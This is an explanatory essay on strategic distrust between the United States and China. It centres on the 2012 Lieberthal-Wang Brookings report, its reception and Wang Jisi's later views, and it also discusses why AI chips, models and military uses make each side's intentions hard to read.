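# Strategic distrust between the United States and China, and how it shapes the reading of AI moves

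## What strategic distrust is and how AI came into it

Strategic distrust is the belief that another state will deliberately harm one's own core interests in pursuing its main long-term goals. Writers on foreign policy use the term mainly for relations between the United States and China. Many Chinese officials and scholars believe that the United States intends to hold China back and weaken Communist Party rule, while many of their American counterparts believe that China intends to replace the United States as the leading power. Both beliefs are older than the current generation of AI, but they matter a great deal for it because much of what either government does with the technology can be read as either hostile or innocent.

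### What the term covers

Lieberthal and Wang (2012), in *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust*, described strategic distrust as an expectation that the other side will seek its long-term goals "at concerted cost to your own side's core prospects and interests". They used "strategic" to mean long-term, not military.

The word "concerted" is important because two large economies often hurt each other without anyone planning it. A Chinese carmaker that wins customers from Ford may put American workers out of work, and an official in Washington can resent this without assuming anything about what Chinese leaders want. Strategic distrust starts when the official concludes that the job losses were part of those leaders' aim.

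Two governments can quarrel over a single issue without distrusting each other's long-term intentions. Their negotiators can fight over a soybean quota, know each other's positions exactly, and settle. But knowing the other side's positions does not remove distrust of its intentions. By early 2012 the American and Chinese governments held more than sixty regular dialogues a year and Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama had met ten times, yet Lieberthal and Wang thought that distrust of long-term intentions was growing.

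Doubt about a single promise is also narrower than strategic distrust. Someone who wonders whether China will really buy the soybeans can ask what its government gains by keeping its word and how well it has kept its word before. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, a study of how policymakers judge one another, treats those two questions as the prudent test of an agreement. The study adds that distrust may lead policymakers to dismiss the other side's cooperative signals, and then the test no longer works. By the Chinese government's account, President Joe Biden assured Xi Jinping in Bali in 2022 that the United States would not seek a new Cold War, revive alliances against China or support Taiwan's independence. The Diplomat (2023) cited these assurances as an example of reassurances that the two sides interpret differently. An official with a narrow doubt would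 check whether Biden had kept each assurance, but one who already assumed American hostility could see him keep them all and still think they did not reflect the real policy.

### Capabilities, intentions and the security dilemma

A state's capabilities are what it is able to do with its ships, factories, laboratories and engineers, and its intentions are what its leaders mean to do with them. Outsiders can judge many capabilities fairly well from satellite images and trade figures. Intentions can't be observed this way, and a new leader can change them within a year, even if capabilities stay the same. Military planners therefore tend to prepare for what a rival could do, which is sensible but looks alarming to the rival.

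The political scientist John Herz named the resulting trap the "security dilemma" in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. Suppose a country fears invasion and sets up anti-ship missiles along its coast, within range of its neighbour's merchant ships. The neighbour's admirals cannot tell whether the missiles are there to stop an invasion or to cut off trade, so they buy destroyers to protect the route. To the first country, the destroyers look like the start of an invasion fleet, so it orders more missiles. Both countries have spent money on weapons and ended up less safe, though each wanted only to protect itself. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) points out that new alliances and military alerts can set off the same sequence.

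Both countries must want only safety for the story to work. If the neighbour did plan to invade, buying the missiles was sensible and a gesture of restraint would have been a mistake. Much of the argument about the United States and China is over which of these situations they are in. *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) leans towards the dilemma. In its opening chapter, Christopher Chivvis writes that states which expect war often take precautions that make it more likely, and that the two countries are following this pattern. A reader who thinks one side's aims are incompatible with the other's safety will not accept this description.

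Strategic distrust also differs from the dilemma in that officials who hold it have largely made up their minds about the other side's intentions, whereas the admirals in the example are unsure what the missiles are for.

### Containment and displacement

Containment is a policy of holding back a rival's power and influence. The term dates back to American policy towards the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In China, it refers to the supposed aim of American policy towards China. Xi long left this accusation to the media and other officials, but in 2023 he made it himself, accusing Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment and suppression of China".

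American writers use the word "containment" more narrowly. Stephen Wertheim, in his chapter for Chivvis and colleagues, lists "Cold War-style containment" as one of three frameworks the United States might adopt, along with strategic competition and competitive coexistence. He treats it as a future option, while Xi uses the word for what is already happening. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much a policy must hold a country back to count as containment. Blocking the sale of one kind of machine holds China back in one area, but whether that amounts to containment depends on how far the restrictions reach and what they are meant to achieve.

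Displacement means taking over another state's position as the leading power in a region or the world. The US Defense Department made this charge against China in its 2018 National Defense Strategy, which forecast that China would seek "Indo-Pacific regional hegemony in the near-term" and later displace the United States to gain "global preeminence". The National Bureau of Asian Research reprints the passage in a survey of the rivalry. The word could also describe China gaining the larger economy and the greater influence simply by growing, but the charge is that China plans to push the United States out.

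Both suspicions could be correct, or both mistaken. An American who believes that China seeks to displace the United States has a reason to favour something like containment.

### From 1949 to the truce of 2025–26

The Communists won China's civil war in 1949 against a government that the United States had armed, and a year later Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other in Korea. Through the 1950s and 1960s China's leaders saw the United States as their greatest threat, until the Soviet Union became a worse one. Mao Zedong and Richard Nixon worked together in the 1970s, although neither trusted the other, according to an Asan Institute publication (2014). For decades afterwards the two governments managed their disputes over Taiwan, human rights and maritime claims, or set them aside for the sake of trade. Their ideological dispute reopened in 1989, when the Chinese army crushed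 the Tiananmen protests and communist governments fell across eastern Europe. Deng Xiaoping responded with a policy of keeping a low profile, because China was far weaker than the United States. The financial crisis of 2008 weakened that reasoning. The American economy had been eight times the size of China's in 2003, but by 2012, on Wang's figures, it was less than three times as large. By then many Chinese officials saw China as a first-class power and the United States as one in long decline.

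The United States turned to open competition with China in 2017–18, when the first Trump administration named China a strategic rival in its main security documents. Tariffs followed, then American limits on AI chip sales from 2022 and a rapid exchange of new tariffs in 2025. Trump and Xi called a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*, each side suspended an extra 24 per cent tariff and kept one of 10 per cent; in September 2026 the two leaders extended the arrangement to 10 January 2027. China also extended the suspension of its ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons, but again for only two months. The analyst Bonnie Glaser told Voice of America, in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical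 minerals*, that the general licensing rules still apply during the suspension. Two-month extensions are roughly what one would expect from governments that can strike bargains but do not trust each other much beyond them, though a hard bargainer with no deeper suspicion might do the same.

### Whose beliefs, and how far their texts show them

The beliefs in question are held by elites, meaning national leaders, officials, military and intelligence staff, legislators, and the scholars who write on policy and advise the rest. Public opinion matters to all of them, but they decide what to buy, ban, sign and refuse. They also leave a large written record of speeches, strategy papers, hearings, party journals and think-tank reports, though it is imperfect evidence of what they think.

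Officials speak for effect, so their public warmth is a poor measure of trust. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he praised "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem". The following week the American government announced a plan for a 20 per cent tariff on China. This does not necessarily mean that either man's warmth was false.

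*Beijing and Washington don't trust each other*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts how Matt Pottinger, who served on the National Security Council under Trump, contrasted a combative speech Xi gave to party leaders with Xi's talk of "win-win" cooperation abroad. Pottinger saw the difference as part of a pattern of deliberate deception. His inference has some force, since people are often franker among their own. But a leader rallying his party is also performing for an audience, and *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* observes that leaders often have domestic reasons to promote distrust of a foreign enemy.

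Chinese scholars write within limits that the Party sets, and those limits can make their work more or less hostile to the United States. Wang noted that the leadership had managed the media to tone down nationalist anger at the United States, so a mild article may be as much a product of policy as a fierce one. He also wrote that cynicism about American motives was so widespread in China that no one would openly affirm that Americans believe what they say about human rights. A foreign reader cannot tell from this whether nobody holds that view or whether those who do are unwilling to publish it.

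American scholars can publish what they like, but many of them move in and out of government. Lieberthal had worked on the National Security Council. The contributors to Chivvis and colleagues include John Culver, who spent thirty-five years at the Central Intelligence Agency, and Fred Bergsten, a former Treasury official. Such people know how decisions are made, but they may also be defending a policy they helped to make or hoping for a post in the next administration, and both are reasons to stay close to the consensus. *Be Unashamedly Wary of China's Rise*, a Washington Examiner piece critical of Lieberthal, called his views a reliable guide to "received, center-of-mass opinion on China". The description was partly a criticism, but it also suggests that his views are useful for finding out what an elite believes.

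### Why AI is a hard case

For much of the past decade, AI was one of the easier parts of the US-China relationship. Researchers from both countries went to the same conferences, and companies competed and collaborated in a fairly open market. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how this changed. Xiao writes that American policy first treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and then as a national security priority.

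Four terms recur in the disputes that followed. Advanced chips are the specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units designed by Nvidia and a few competitors, that do the parallel calculations needed to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers release a model with open weights when they publish its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stresses, modify it without restriction. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first model the "student" and the second the "teacher".

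The same chips and models have civil and military uses. Michael O'Hanlon, writing in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, expects the main military uses in the near term to be sorting intelligence, managing a battle against hundreds of incoming missiles and drones, and steering swarms of robots. A system that finds ships in satellite pictures works much like one that finds tumours in scans. The buyers are also hard to sort into civil and military, and officials can tell very little from a firm's order about how the chips will be used. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional committee figures in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD,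 which are best known for online shopping, messaging, web search and electric cars. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it alleges have Chinese military backing.

Both governments have tied AI to national power, which makes the consequences of misjudging the other side more serious. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030. American government documents under Trump use the phrase "winning the AI race". Once officials think of AI as a race, they count a rival's ordinary commercial success as a loss for their own side and find it harder to say which advances would be harmless.

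Progress in AI is also difficult to observe. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and enriching uranium takes large, distinctive plants. Data centres are visible too, but a trained model is a file that a company can keep to itself for months. Patricia Kim, another of the Brookings contributors, judges AI "significantly harder to monitor" than nuclear technology. Her concern is with terrorists and rogue states, but inspectors checking on a great power would face much of the same difficulty. Xiao writes about governments directly, arguing that such an opaque and fast-changing technology makes intentions difficult to verify, which leads to fear of strategic miscalculation as well as of accidents.

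David Edelman gives an example in the same collection. Around 2020, he writes, serious defence officials in both capitals were almost convinced that the other country was putting AI in or near the command of its nuclear weapons, even though everyone understood how brittle AI was at the time. In November 2024, Biden and Xi publicly agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Edelman finds the statement hopeful, and it put both leaders on record, but it gave neither government a way to inspect the other's command system.

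## The 2012 report by Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi

In March 2012, ten years before the first American controls on AI chips, the Brookings Institution in Washington published a report by the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal and the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi on what each of their governments feared about the other's long-term aims. Lieberthal had been President Bill Clinton's national security director for Asia. Wang was dean of international studies at Peking University and, as VOA's *US, China Experts Warn of Growing Bilateral Distrust* (2012) noted, sat on an advisory committee of China's foreign ministry. His research centre published a Chinese translation of the report. A few weeks before the report came out, Xi Jinping, then vice-president, had given a speech in Washington that put mutual trust first among the problems the two countries had to solve.

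### Two authors and no survey

Lieberthal and Wang each wrote the account of his own government's views. Neither changed the other's account, so neither could soften the other side's reasons for distrusting his country. They wrote the analysis and recommendations together.

Lieberthal and Wang sought to describe a broad group of national decision-makers, wider than the top two or three leaders but not the general public. Neither held an official post at the time, and each offered his "best understanding" of his own country after many years of work on the relationship. They relied on their own knowledge and ran no survey or systematic interviews. A reader therefore can't tell how many officials held a given belief, how firmly they held it, or whether it was more common in the navy than in the finance ministry. The two men also didn't put the same questions to both elites, so their conclusion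 that distrust was more the accepted wisdom in Beijing than in Washington rests on comparing one man's impressions with the other's.

Lieberthal and Wang acknowledged that leaders disagree among themselves and that it is always hard to separate what leaders think from what they have to say. Both leaderships might also change soon, since China was about to replace most of its top officials and the United States had an election in November. The report is a good guide to the suspicions that senior people voiced in early 2012, but a much weaker guide to how many of them believed each one.

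Wang's remarks on climate change show how a phrase like "the Chinese view" can hide differences of opinion. He wrote that many Chinese economists and opinion leaders considered the whole subject a Western conspiracy to slow the growth of poorer countries and sell them low-carbon technology. China's national leaders, many of them trained in science or engineering, may not have believed this. But Wang thought they ran a political risk if they sounded too enthusiastic about a green economy, so their public statements would not have revealed any disagreement.

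### What Wang said Chinese leaders believed

Wang traced the recent hardening of Chinese opinion to four beliefs that spread after the 2008 financial crisis. One was that China had become a first-class power and deserved to be treated as one. The country had come through the crisis well, overtaken Japan as the second-largest economy and hosted the Beijing Olympics, and its leaders did not credit the American-led order for any of this.

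Another belief was that the United States was in long-term decline. Wang wrote that the American economy's lead was narrowing so quickly that China would need years rather than decades to overtake it. China's top leaders were more cautious than its commentators. They did not think that anyone yet seriously challenged American power, and they knew that an American slump would hurt China's exports and the value of its American government bonds.

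Many Chinese officials also thought that other emerging powers, including India, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, were joining China in challenging Western dominance. Many believed that China's model, in which a strong political leadership manages the economy and society, offered developing countries an alternative to Western democracy.

In Wang's account, this confidence made Beijing worry more about the United States. Chinese elites assumed that America's ultimate goal was to keep its dominance, so they believed that Washington had more reason to stop China as it grew stronger. They also suspected the United States of wanting to bring down Communist Party rule. The Party calls this supposed effort to change China's political system without war "peaceful evolution", and Wang later returned to this fear in an essay on how Beijing sees Washington.

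Chinese officials had specific grievances that fit this view. Relations between Beijing and Taipei improved greatly after the Kuomintang, the Taiwanese party friendlier to the mainland, returned to power in 2008, but the United States kept selling Taiwan advanced weapons. Chinese officials concluded that Washington would disregard their interests as long as China was the weaker power. The United States was also increasing ship and aircraft surveillance near China's borders. China's military leaders considered this deliberately provocative, since no other country, not even Russia, faced such pressure every day.

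In November 2011, the Obama administration announced a strategic "pivot" to Asia. It would rotate marines through Darwin in northern Australia and build closer military ties with the Philippines. Chinese leaders had expected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to keep the Americans busy and give China about twenty years to concentrate on growth. The Americans were now leaving those wars, and many in Beijing suspected that China was their next target.

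Wang reported these beliefs without saying how far he shared them. Some are better supported than others. The marine deployment in Darwin and the arms sales did happen, but he presents the claim that the Americans arranged the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize for the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo only as something Chinese leaders widely believed.

### What Lieberthal said American leaders believed

Lieberthal, by contrast, wrote in his half of the report that strategic distrust was not the dominant view among national decision-makers in Washington. Most of them believed that a broadly constructive long-term relationship with a stronger China was possible and worth having. They thought the United States could not significantly constrain China's growth and should not want to. But they also saw China's future as undecided and wanted to be ready in case their optimism proved wrong.

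The most general worry among American officials was that Chinese leaders thought in zero-sum terms, counting every American gain as a Chinese loss. Naval planners worried more concretely that China meant to keep American forces out of waters they would have to cross to defend allies. They inferred this because China had acquired or was developing an anti-carrier missile, a stealth fighter and an aircraft carrier, and because some Chinese military writers wanted to limit what other navies could do in the "near seas" off China's coast.

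Hackers working from China had copied large amounts of American companies' confidential data, along with engineering data for the F-35 fighter. American leaders had begun to suspect that the theft was integral to China's plan for development and defence.

China's handling of rare earth metals in 2010–11 added to American suspicion. These metals go into many electronic, military and clean-energy products, and China supplied more than 90 per cent of them when it restricted exports. The government gave mainly environmental reasons, but by 2011 foreign firms could get enough of the metals only by moving production to China, where they ran a greater risk of losing their technology. Lieberthal wrote that, whatever China had intended, the episode made Americans worry about how it would behave once it could dictate terms in more industries.

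American officials also could not see how China made decisions. In January 2011 China's new stealth fighter made its first test flight just as the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, arrived in Beijing to restart high-level military talks. Many Americans took the flight as an insult. It might equally have meant that China's military and diplomats were not talking to each other, but China hides relations between its soldiers and civilians so well that nobody in Washington could tell.

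### How agencies and Congress made distrust routine

A government can act on distrust that most of its leaders do not share, because it has agencies whose job is to expect the worst. Lieberthal gave the military as the clearest example. Its planners must build forces for the worst case, and because a major weapon can take ten to twenty years to go from decision to service, they choose weapons based on what China might become by then.

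The intelligence agencies were suspicious for a different reason. They were collecting internal communications in which important Chinese officials assumed a zero-sum contest. Analysts tended to treat these remarks as China's real objectives because they were not meant for the public. The FBI, which investigates spying and hacking inside the United States, was overwhelmed with intrusions from servers in China. Lieberthal thought that such agencies, and therefore their distrust, had gained influence over policy since the attacks of September 2001.

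Congress had its own doubts about China and passed laws that reflected them. It required the Defense Department to write an annual report on China's military development, and a report on that subject is likely to make its readers more worried. It also barred the executive branch from funding joint work with China in space and in science more broadly, which removed one possible way of building trust. Members used their power over appointments to press for officials who were vigilant about China.

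Wang's half has no comparable account of the Chinese state. He wrote that the view of the United States as the greatest threat to national security was especially common in the defence and security establishments and in the Party's ideological organisations, and that China had built up powerful counterintelligence and cybersecurity forces. But he did not explain how these bodies influence decisions, which was the subject American readers had the most to learn about.

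### The loop

Together, the two halves of the report show how distrust reinforces itself. Chinese officials and commentators assume that the leading power must try to hold back the country in second place. They write this in the Chinese media, and American intelligence finds that they also assume it in private. American officials then reason that leaders who think this way must see the whole relationship as zero-sum, and may want to push the United States out of first place. Some argue that it is prudent to assume China wants to weaken the United States, and to interpret and answer its actions accordingly. The Pentagon plans for a war in the western Pacific and buys weapons to fight it. Chinese officials take both as proof that the United States is trying to hold China back.

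The sequence has a different trigger from a security dilemma, in which admirals react to missiles. Here the Americans are reacting to a Chinese belief about Americans, which no agreement to remove missiles would change.

The American inference in the middle of the loop is the weakest step. Chinese leaders who meant to displace the United States would probably talk about American containment, but so would leaders who were merely afraid of it, so the talk alone is poor evidence of their intentions. Similarly, the loop explains how distrust could grow between two governments that meant each other no harm, but it isn't evidence that this was true of the United States and China.

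### Three sources of distrust

Lieberthal and Wang traced the distrust to three sources: different political traditions and values, a poor understanding of how the other country makes policy, and a belief on both sides that the gap in power was narrowing. They did not expect either country's values or political system to change much, so they thought it more realistic to work on the poor understanding and the fears about power.

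Their examples of poor understanding mostly show that each side tended to overestimate how carefully the other planned and coordinated its actions. When Chinese state-owned companies bought firms abroad, Americans often saw the purchases as part of a grand strategy, in which China's leaders used economic, military and political means together towards long-term goals. Lieberthal and Wang thought that most of these companies were making separate commercial decisions. Chinese officials made the same mistake about American charities, churches and news organisations. They typically believed that these groups worked for the US government, especially the CIA, and denials did little to change their minds. Political psychologists had described the same error in other rivalries.

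The error matters most when a government breaks a promise. China had repeatedly promised to protect foreign firms' intellectual property but had not done so effectively, and American officials blamed bad faith. Lieberthal thought that in many cases the central government could not make provincial officials and companies obey, but when Chinese negotiators said so, the Americans tended to dismiss it as an excuse. A government that never meant to keep its promise would, however, say the same thing. Knowing more about Chinese politics would help an American official tell the difference in some cases, and this is probably the report's strongest argument for trying to understand the other side better.

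The proposal for easing fears about power is less convincing. Lieberthal and Wang wanted the two countries to work together more effectively on international problems. Such cooperation might persuade each government that the other could be useful, but China would keep catching up at the same speed. Lieberthal and Wang do not explain why an American who feared being overtaken would fear it any less.

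### Different fears in Beijing and Washington

Chinese and American leaders distrusted each other for different reasons. Chinese leaders drew on history, above all the "hundred years of humiliation" at the hands of foreign powers, and feared for the survival of their political system as well as for China's place in the world. American leaders worried about their economy and partisan conflict, but they did not fear that China would bring down their system of government. Their distrust came from uncertainty about how a much stronger China would use its strength.

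This led to different expectations. Both governments wanted a normal relationship between great powers, but the Americans thought this quite possible, while the Chinese thought it much less likely. Lieberthal and Wang write that American officials noticed the Chinese pessimism and became more worried about China's own intentions, so distrust on one side again increased distrust on the other.

The difference also affects how each side could reassure the other. To calm Chinese fears, an American president would have to persuade the Party that the United States accepted its rule, and American criticism of China's human rights record makes that nearly impossible. Americans want to know how China will behave when it is stronger, and Chinese leaders cannot settle that question by behaving well while it is weaker.

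The two sides disagreed even about how to build trust. American officials wanted to start with practical work on problems such as North Korea's nuclear programme and see whether trust followed. Chinese officials preferred to agree first on what kind of relationship the two countries had, and they chose the wording carefully. The habit of seeking an agreed description of the relationship has lasted. When Trump and Xi agreed on "strategic stability" at their Beijing summit in May 2026, Zongyuan Zoe Liu pointed out on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Relations* page that the two governments defined the phrase differently.

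### The remedies

Lieberthal and Wang offered their proposals as illustrations and admitted that they did not agree on every detail. Several were economic. They wanted Chinese companies to invest directly in American infrastructure and businesses, so that influential people in China would have money at stake in good relations, as many American executives already did. An investment treaty would support this. They also asked China to show American officials more of how its political system works.

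The Obama administration was reviewing its export controls, the government rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad and to whom. Chinese officials had long regarded these controls as a sign of fundamental distrust and blamed them for much of the American trade deficit with China. Lieberthal and Wang urged Washington to finish the review before the November election. They expected the new rules to cover fewer technologies, chiefly those that clearly affected national security and that China could not easily buy elsewhere. They warned that failing to finish the review would damage American credibility and deepen Chinese distrust. The controls on AI chips that began in 2022 took American policy in the opposite direction, although a supporter could say that even the narrower rules would have covered advanced chips.

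Lieberthal and Wang's military proposals centred on what forces and routine operations would let China defend its core interests while the United States still met its obligations to its allies. They acknowledged that the answer would be uncomfortable. China would have to give up hope of dominating the seas out to the first island chain, the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and the United States would have to adjust to Chinese weapons that already threatened its ships. They suggested that each side hold back some of its most destabilising new weapons and that the two governments discuss Korea, Taiwan, space and nuclear forces. On cybersecurity, where the two governments did not share a definition of an attack, they wanted talks on common terms and rules. They also proposed that the United States and China hold regular three-way meetings with Japan and, separately,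 with India.

Most of these proposals call for more talks, even though the two governments were already in constant talks. Lieberthal argued in Brookings' *U.S., China Must Overcome Mutual Distrust* that the existing talks avoided the hardest subjects. If the new dialogues failed, Lieberthal and Wang wrote, both governments should work out how to cooperate and avoid conflict while still distrusting each other.

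### How the first readers took it

American newspapers focused mostly on Wang's half of the report. The New York Times opened *Chinese Insider Offers Rare Glimpse of U.S.-China Frictions* (2012) by reporting that China's senior leaders increasingly saw the competition as zero-sum. The Washington Examiner cited the same material as a reason to be wary of China. According to VOA's *US-China Study Authors Defend Findings* (2012), the Global Times, a Party newspaper, complained that Western media had put "relatively unoptimistic, frank statements" under a magnifying glass. Lieberthal replied that he and Wang really were worried.

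Lieberthal and Wang Jisi had hoped that each side would grow less suspicious once it understood the other's fears. Some American readers grew more suspicious instead. They took Chinese leaders' expectation of American hostility as evidence of Chinese hostility, as the officials in the report had done. Yaping Wang (2012), in *Is U.S.-China Distrust Inevitable?*, complained that alarmists were misusing the report to call for stronger precautions against China.

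Yaping Wang, an editor at the Carnegie Endowment, also made the most serious early criticism, which was that after years of argument both governments already knew each other's views on arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance flights. The disputes continued because their interests conflicted, and more explanation would not change that. Yaping Wang did not think the whole relationship was zero-sum, and regarded some friction as a healthy sign as it matured.

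Lieberthal accepted part of this. He told NPR in *'Strategic Distrust' Between U.S. And China* (2012) that there were real conflicts of interest and that diplomacy could reduce but not eliminate them, as nuclear arms talks had during the Cold War. The report had also distinguished between knowing the other side's positions and trusting its intentions. Still, the criticism holds for much of the military agenda. An American admiral who fully understood why China wanted his ships out of its near seas would still need to be able to enter them to defend allies such as Japan.

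In *Strategic Distrust in the Age of China's Rise* (2012), Steven Denney, then a graduate student at Yonsei University in Seoul, found the American half of the report less candid than the Chinese half. He objected that Lieberthal never convincingly answered the Chinese charge that the US pivot to Asia was containment under another name, a charge Denney thought was correct. Lieberthal's job was to explain American worries, not to reply to Wang, so the omission does not show that he had no answer. It does show a weakness in the report's design, because neither author questioned the other's account and readers get little help in judging whether a suspicion is true.

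Keck (2014), in *The US and China Are Right to Distrust Each Other*, doubted that the distrust needed fixing, since trust is rare between states. But Lieberthal and Wang's definition is stronger than an ordinary lack of trust, because a government can decline to rely on its neighbour's good will without believing that the neighbour means to harm it.

### Wang's later verdicts

In the week the report was published, Lieberthal told a seminar in Beijing that people on both sides increasingly expected the two countries to be "antagonistic in 15 years", the New York Times reported. Relations became antagonistic sooner than that. Medeiros, in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, dates the start of open strategic competition to 2018. According to Steinberg (2020), in *What Went Wrong?*, almost all policymakers in both American parties agreed by 2020 that relations had worsened dramatically.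 Lieberthal's statement that most American decision-makers did not share the distrust was out of date within a few years.

Wang looked back at the report in a speech in Beijing in February 2021. Distrust had "deepened rather than diminished", he said in the version published as Wang (2021), *How China and the U.S. Can Prevent Further Damage*. He thought China probably knew America better than it knew any other country, but he doubted that this knowledge could produce trust in American intentions. He no longer saw rebuilding trust as the main task, and thought it was more urgent to stop distrust from separating the two economies and leading to a head-on confrontation.

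This was close to the fallback of 2012, and it conceded a good deal to Yaping Wang. It is a weaker test of the original remedy, better understanding. China had grown stronger and both countries had changed leaders in the meantime, so distrust might have deepened for those reasons even if better understanding had helped a little. Wang Jisi had not given up on that remedy, and in the same speech he still asked scholars and officials to learn how the other side thinks.

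By December 2025 he was more doubtful. In a talk reported in The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025), he said people can eventually resolve disagreements about facts, such as China's growth rate, but in disagreements about intentions each side has its own evidence and calls the other's view a misperception. He said greater familiarity had produced more hawks in both countries, whereas Mao and Nixon had managed a degree of strategic trust while knowing far less about each other's countries. He put the chance of a US-China military conflict within ten years at 30 per cent.

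### The 2026 essay with David Lampton

Wang later wrote an essay with David Lampton, an American China scholar at Johns Hopkins University who had interviewed him at length for a biographical chapter. *America and China at the Edge of Ruin* (Lampton and Wang, 2026), published in the March/April 2026 issue of Foreign Affairs, gives a single joint account, whereas the 2012 report kept the two national accounts separate. Lampton said on the Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin* episode that the essay had been easy to write because they agreed on so much. Agreement between two veterans of the years of engagement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the officials now in charge think, and Lampton himself remarked that most analysis in the two countries was moving in opposite directions.

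Lampton and Wang argued that the relationship had changed from cautious engagement to tense rivalry in the early 2010s, about when the first report appeared. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Edge of Ruin* (2026) summarizes their view that each country now saw the other as the main threat to its values, its political legitimacy and its vital interests. In 2012, only the Chinese had feared for their political legitimacy. If Lampton and Wang are right, much of the old asymmetry has gone, and the Americans have come to distrust China in much the way the Chinese already distrusted them.

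They worried most about an accidental war. A collision at sea or in the air could set off a chain of responses that neither government fully controlled, and the rivalry had become so self-reinforcing that the first responses would be hostile. They proposed a "new normalization" in which each country made room for the other in the international system and in Asian security. Trump's planned visit to Beijing offered an opening, and they suggested, surprisingly, that the two governments begin with Taiwan.

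Trump made the visit in May. Two months later, FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) said American commitments to Taiwan had become more confused, partly because of the summit and partly because senior Kuomintang politicians had been visiting Beijing and the United States. Medeiros also thought the risk of miscalculation was rising. In his view, Washington had put deal-making ahead of competition, which was making Beijing more confident.

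## The Chinese case that the United States seeks to contain China

Nine years after his report with Lieberthal, Wang Jisi returned to the Chinese fear of American subversion in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Plot Against China?* (Wang, 2021). He wrote that most Chinese observers now thought the United States was "driven by fear and envy to contain China in every possible way". Many people in Washington said the rivalry began because China had become aggressive and forced the United States to respond. Officials in Beijing traced it much further back, to what they saw as decades of American meddling meant to weaken the Party's hold on power.

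The Chinese case combines the charges of containment and peaceful evolution. An American government could want one without the other. It might welcome a rich and strong China that held free elections, or it might try to slow China's growth no matter who ruled it. Chinese officials usually treat the two as a single aim, but different evidence bears on each.

### The "hidden hand"

Wang begins in the mid-1950s, when Chinese leaders took note of support by the United States and its allies for anticommunist revolts in Hungary and Poland. For the next two decades, guarding against peaceful evolution stayed at the top of the Party's agenda. Deng Xiaoping's opening to the world in the late 1970s brought in American trade and civic groups, but these closer ties also fed suspicion because they gave Americans a way to spread dissent. The Tiananmen protests of 1989 seemed to confirm this worry, as American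 media covered them intensely and the United States and its allies imposed sanctions after the crackdown.

Ever since, Wang writes, the Party has suspected an American "hidden hand" behind any political turmoil at home. The leader of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Party suppressed in the late 1990s, fled to the United States, and the House of Representatives denounced China's persecution of his followers. The Party blamed the 2008 riot in Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, on long-term American support for Tibetan exiles led by the Dalai Lama, who had met American presidents nine times since 1991. Chinese officials said that people abroad had planned the July 2009 riots in Xinjiang and that Uyghur activists in the United States were behind them. They also believed that the American government and private American groups had helped stage Hong Kong's 2014 street protests.

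Wang thinks Taiwan has caused more distrust than any of these. In 1995 the United States gave the island's leader, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. China responded with military exercises near Taiwan, and in the spring of 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. This left Chinese leaders with little doubt that the United States would keep obstructing unification.

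Much of what is on this list happened, but the American acts often came after the unrest. The sanctions of 1989 followed the crackdown. Congress passed its Xinjiang law in 2020, eleven years after the riots and a year after human rights groups accused China of detaining at least a million people there. Punishing China for a crackdown is interference by the Party's standards, but it does not show that Americans organised the protest. Wang offers no evidence that they did. He writes of "perceived" attempts and "alleged" interventions, and attributes the claim of a plot to officials. Tibet is a better case for the Party because American support for the Dalai Lama came before the riot, though meeting an exiled leader is very different from planning violence in Lhasa.

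### One plan with many American hands

The Party sees these episodes as parts of one American strategy to "westernize" (*xihua*) and "split" (*fenhua*) China, and so keep it from becoming a great power. Westernizing China would end Party rule, and splitting it would take away territory such as Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Party leaders think Americans used such methods in the "color revolutions" in former Soviet states in the 2000s and in the Arab revolts of 2010–11, and expect them to do the same in China.

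Chinese officials can see a single American strategy only if they assume that very different Americans are working together. According to Wang, China's central government and official media do not distinguish between the executive branch, Congress, the American press and private organisations. They treat a critical newspaper article and a House resolution as parts of one well-organised campaign, and call Chinese citizens who have had American backing "stooges" or "political tools".

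Lieberthal and Wang had described this mistaken belief in a coordinated American campaign in 2012, but Chinese leaders don't always act as if they hold it. According to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), Chinese officials have encouraged frequent contact between Trump and Xi because they assume that a closely involved president is less likely to turn against China. They know that most of the American national security establishment wants a tougher policy than Trump's. Courting Trump as a check on his own officials would make little sense if he and they were all carrying out one plan. Chinese leaders may believe in a single campaign less firmly than their media suggest, or they may think that Americans disagree only about tactics.

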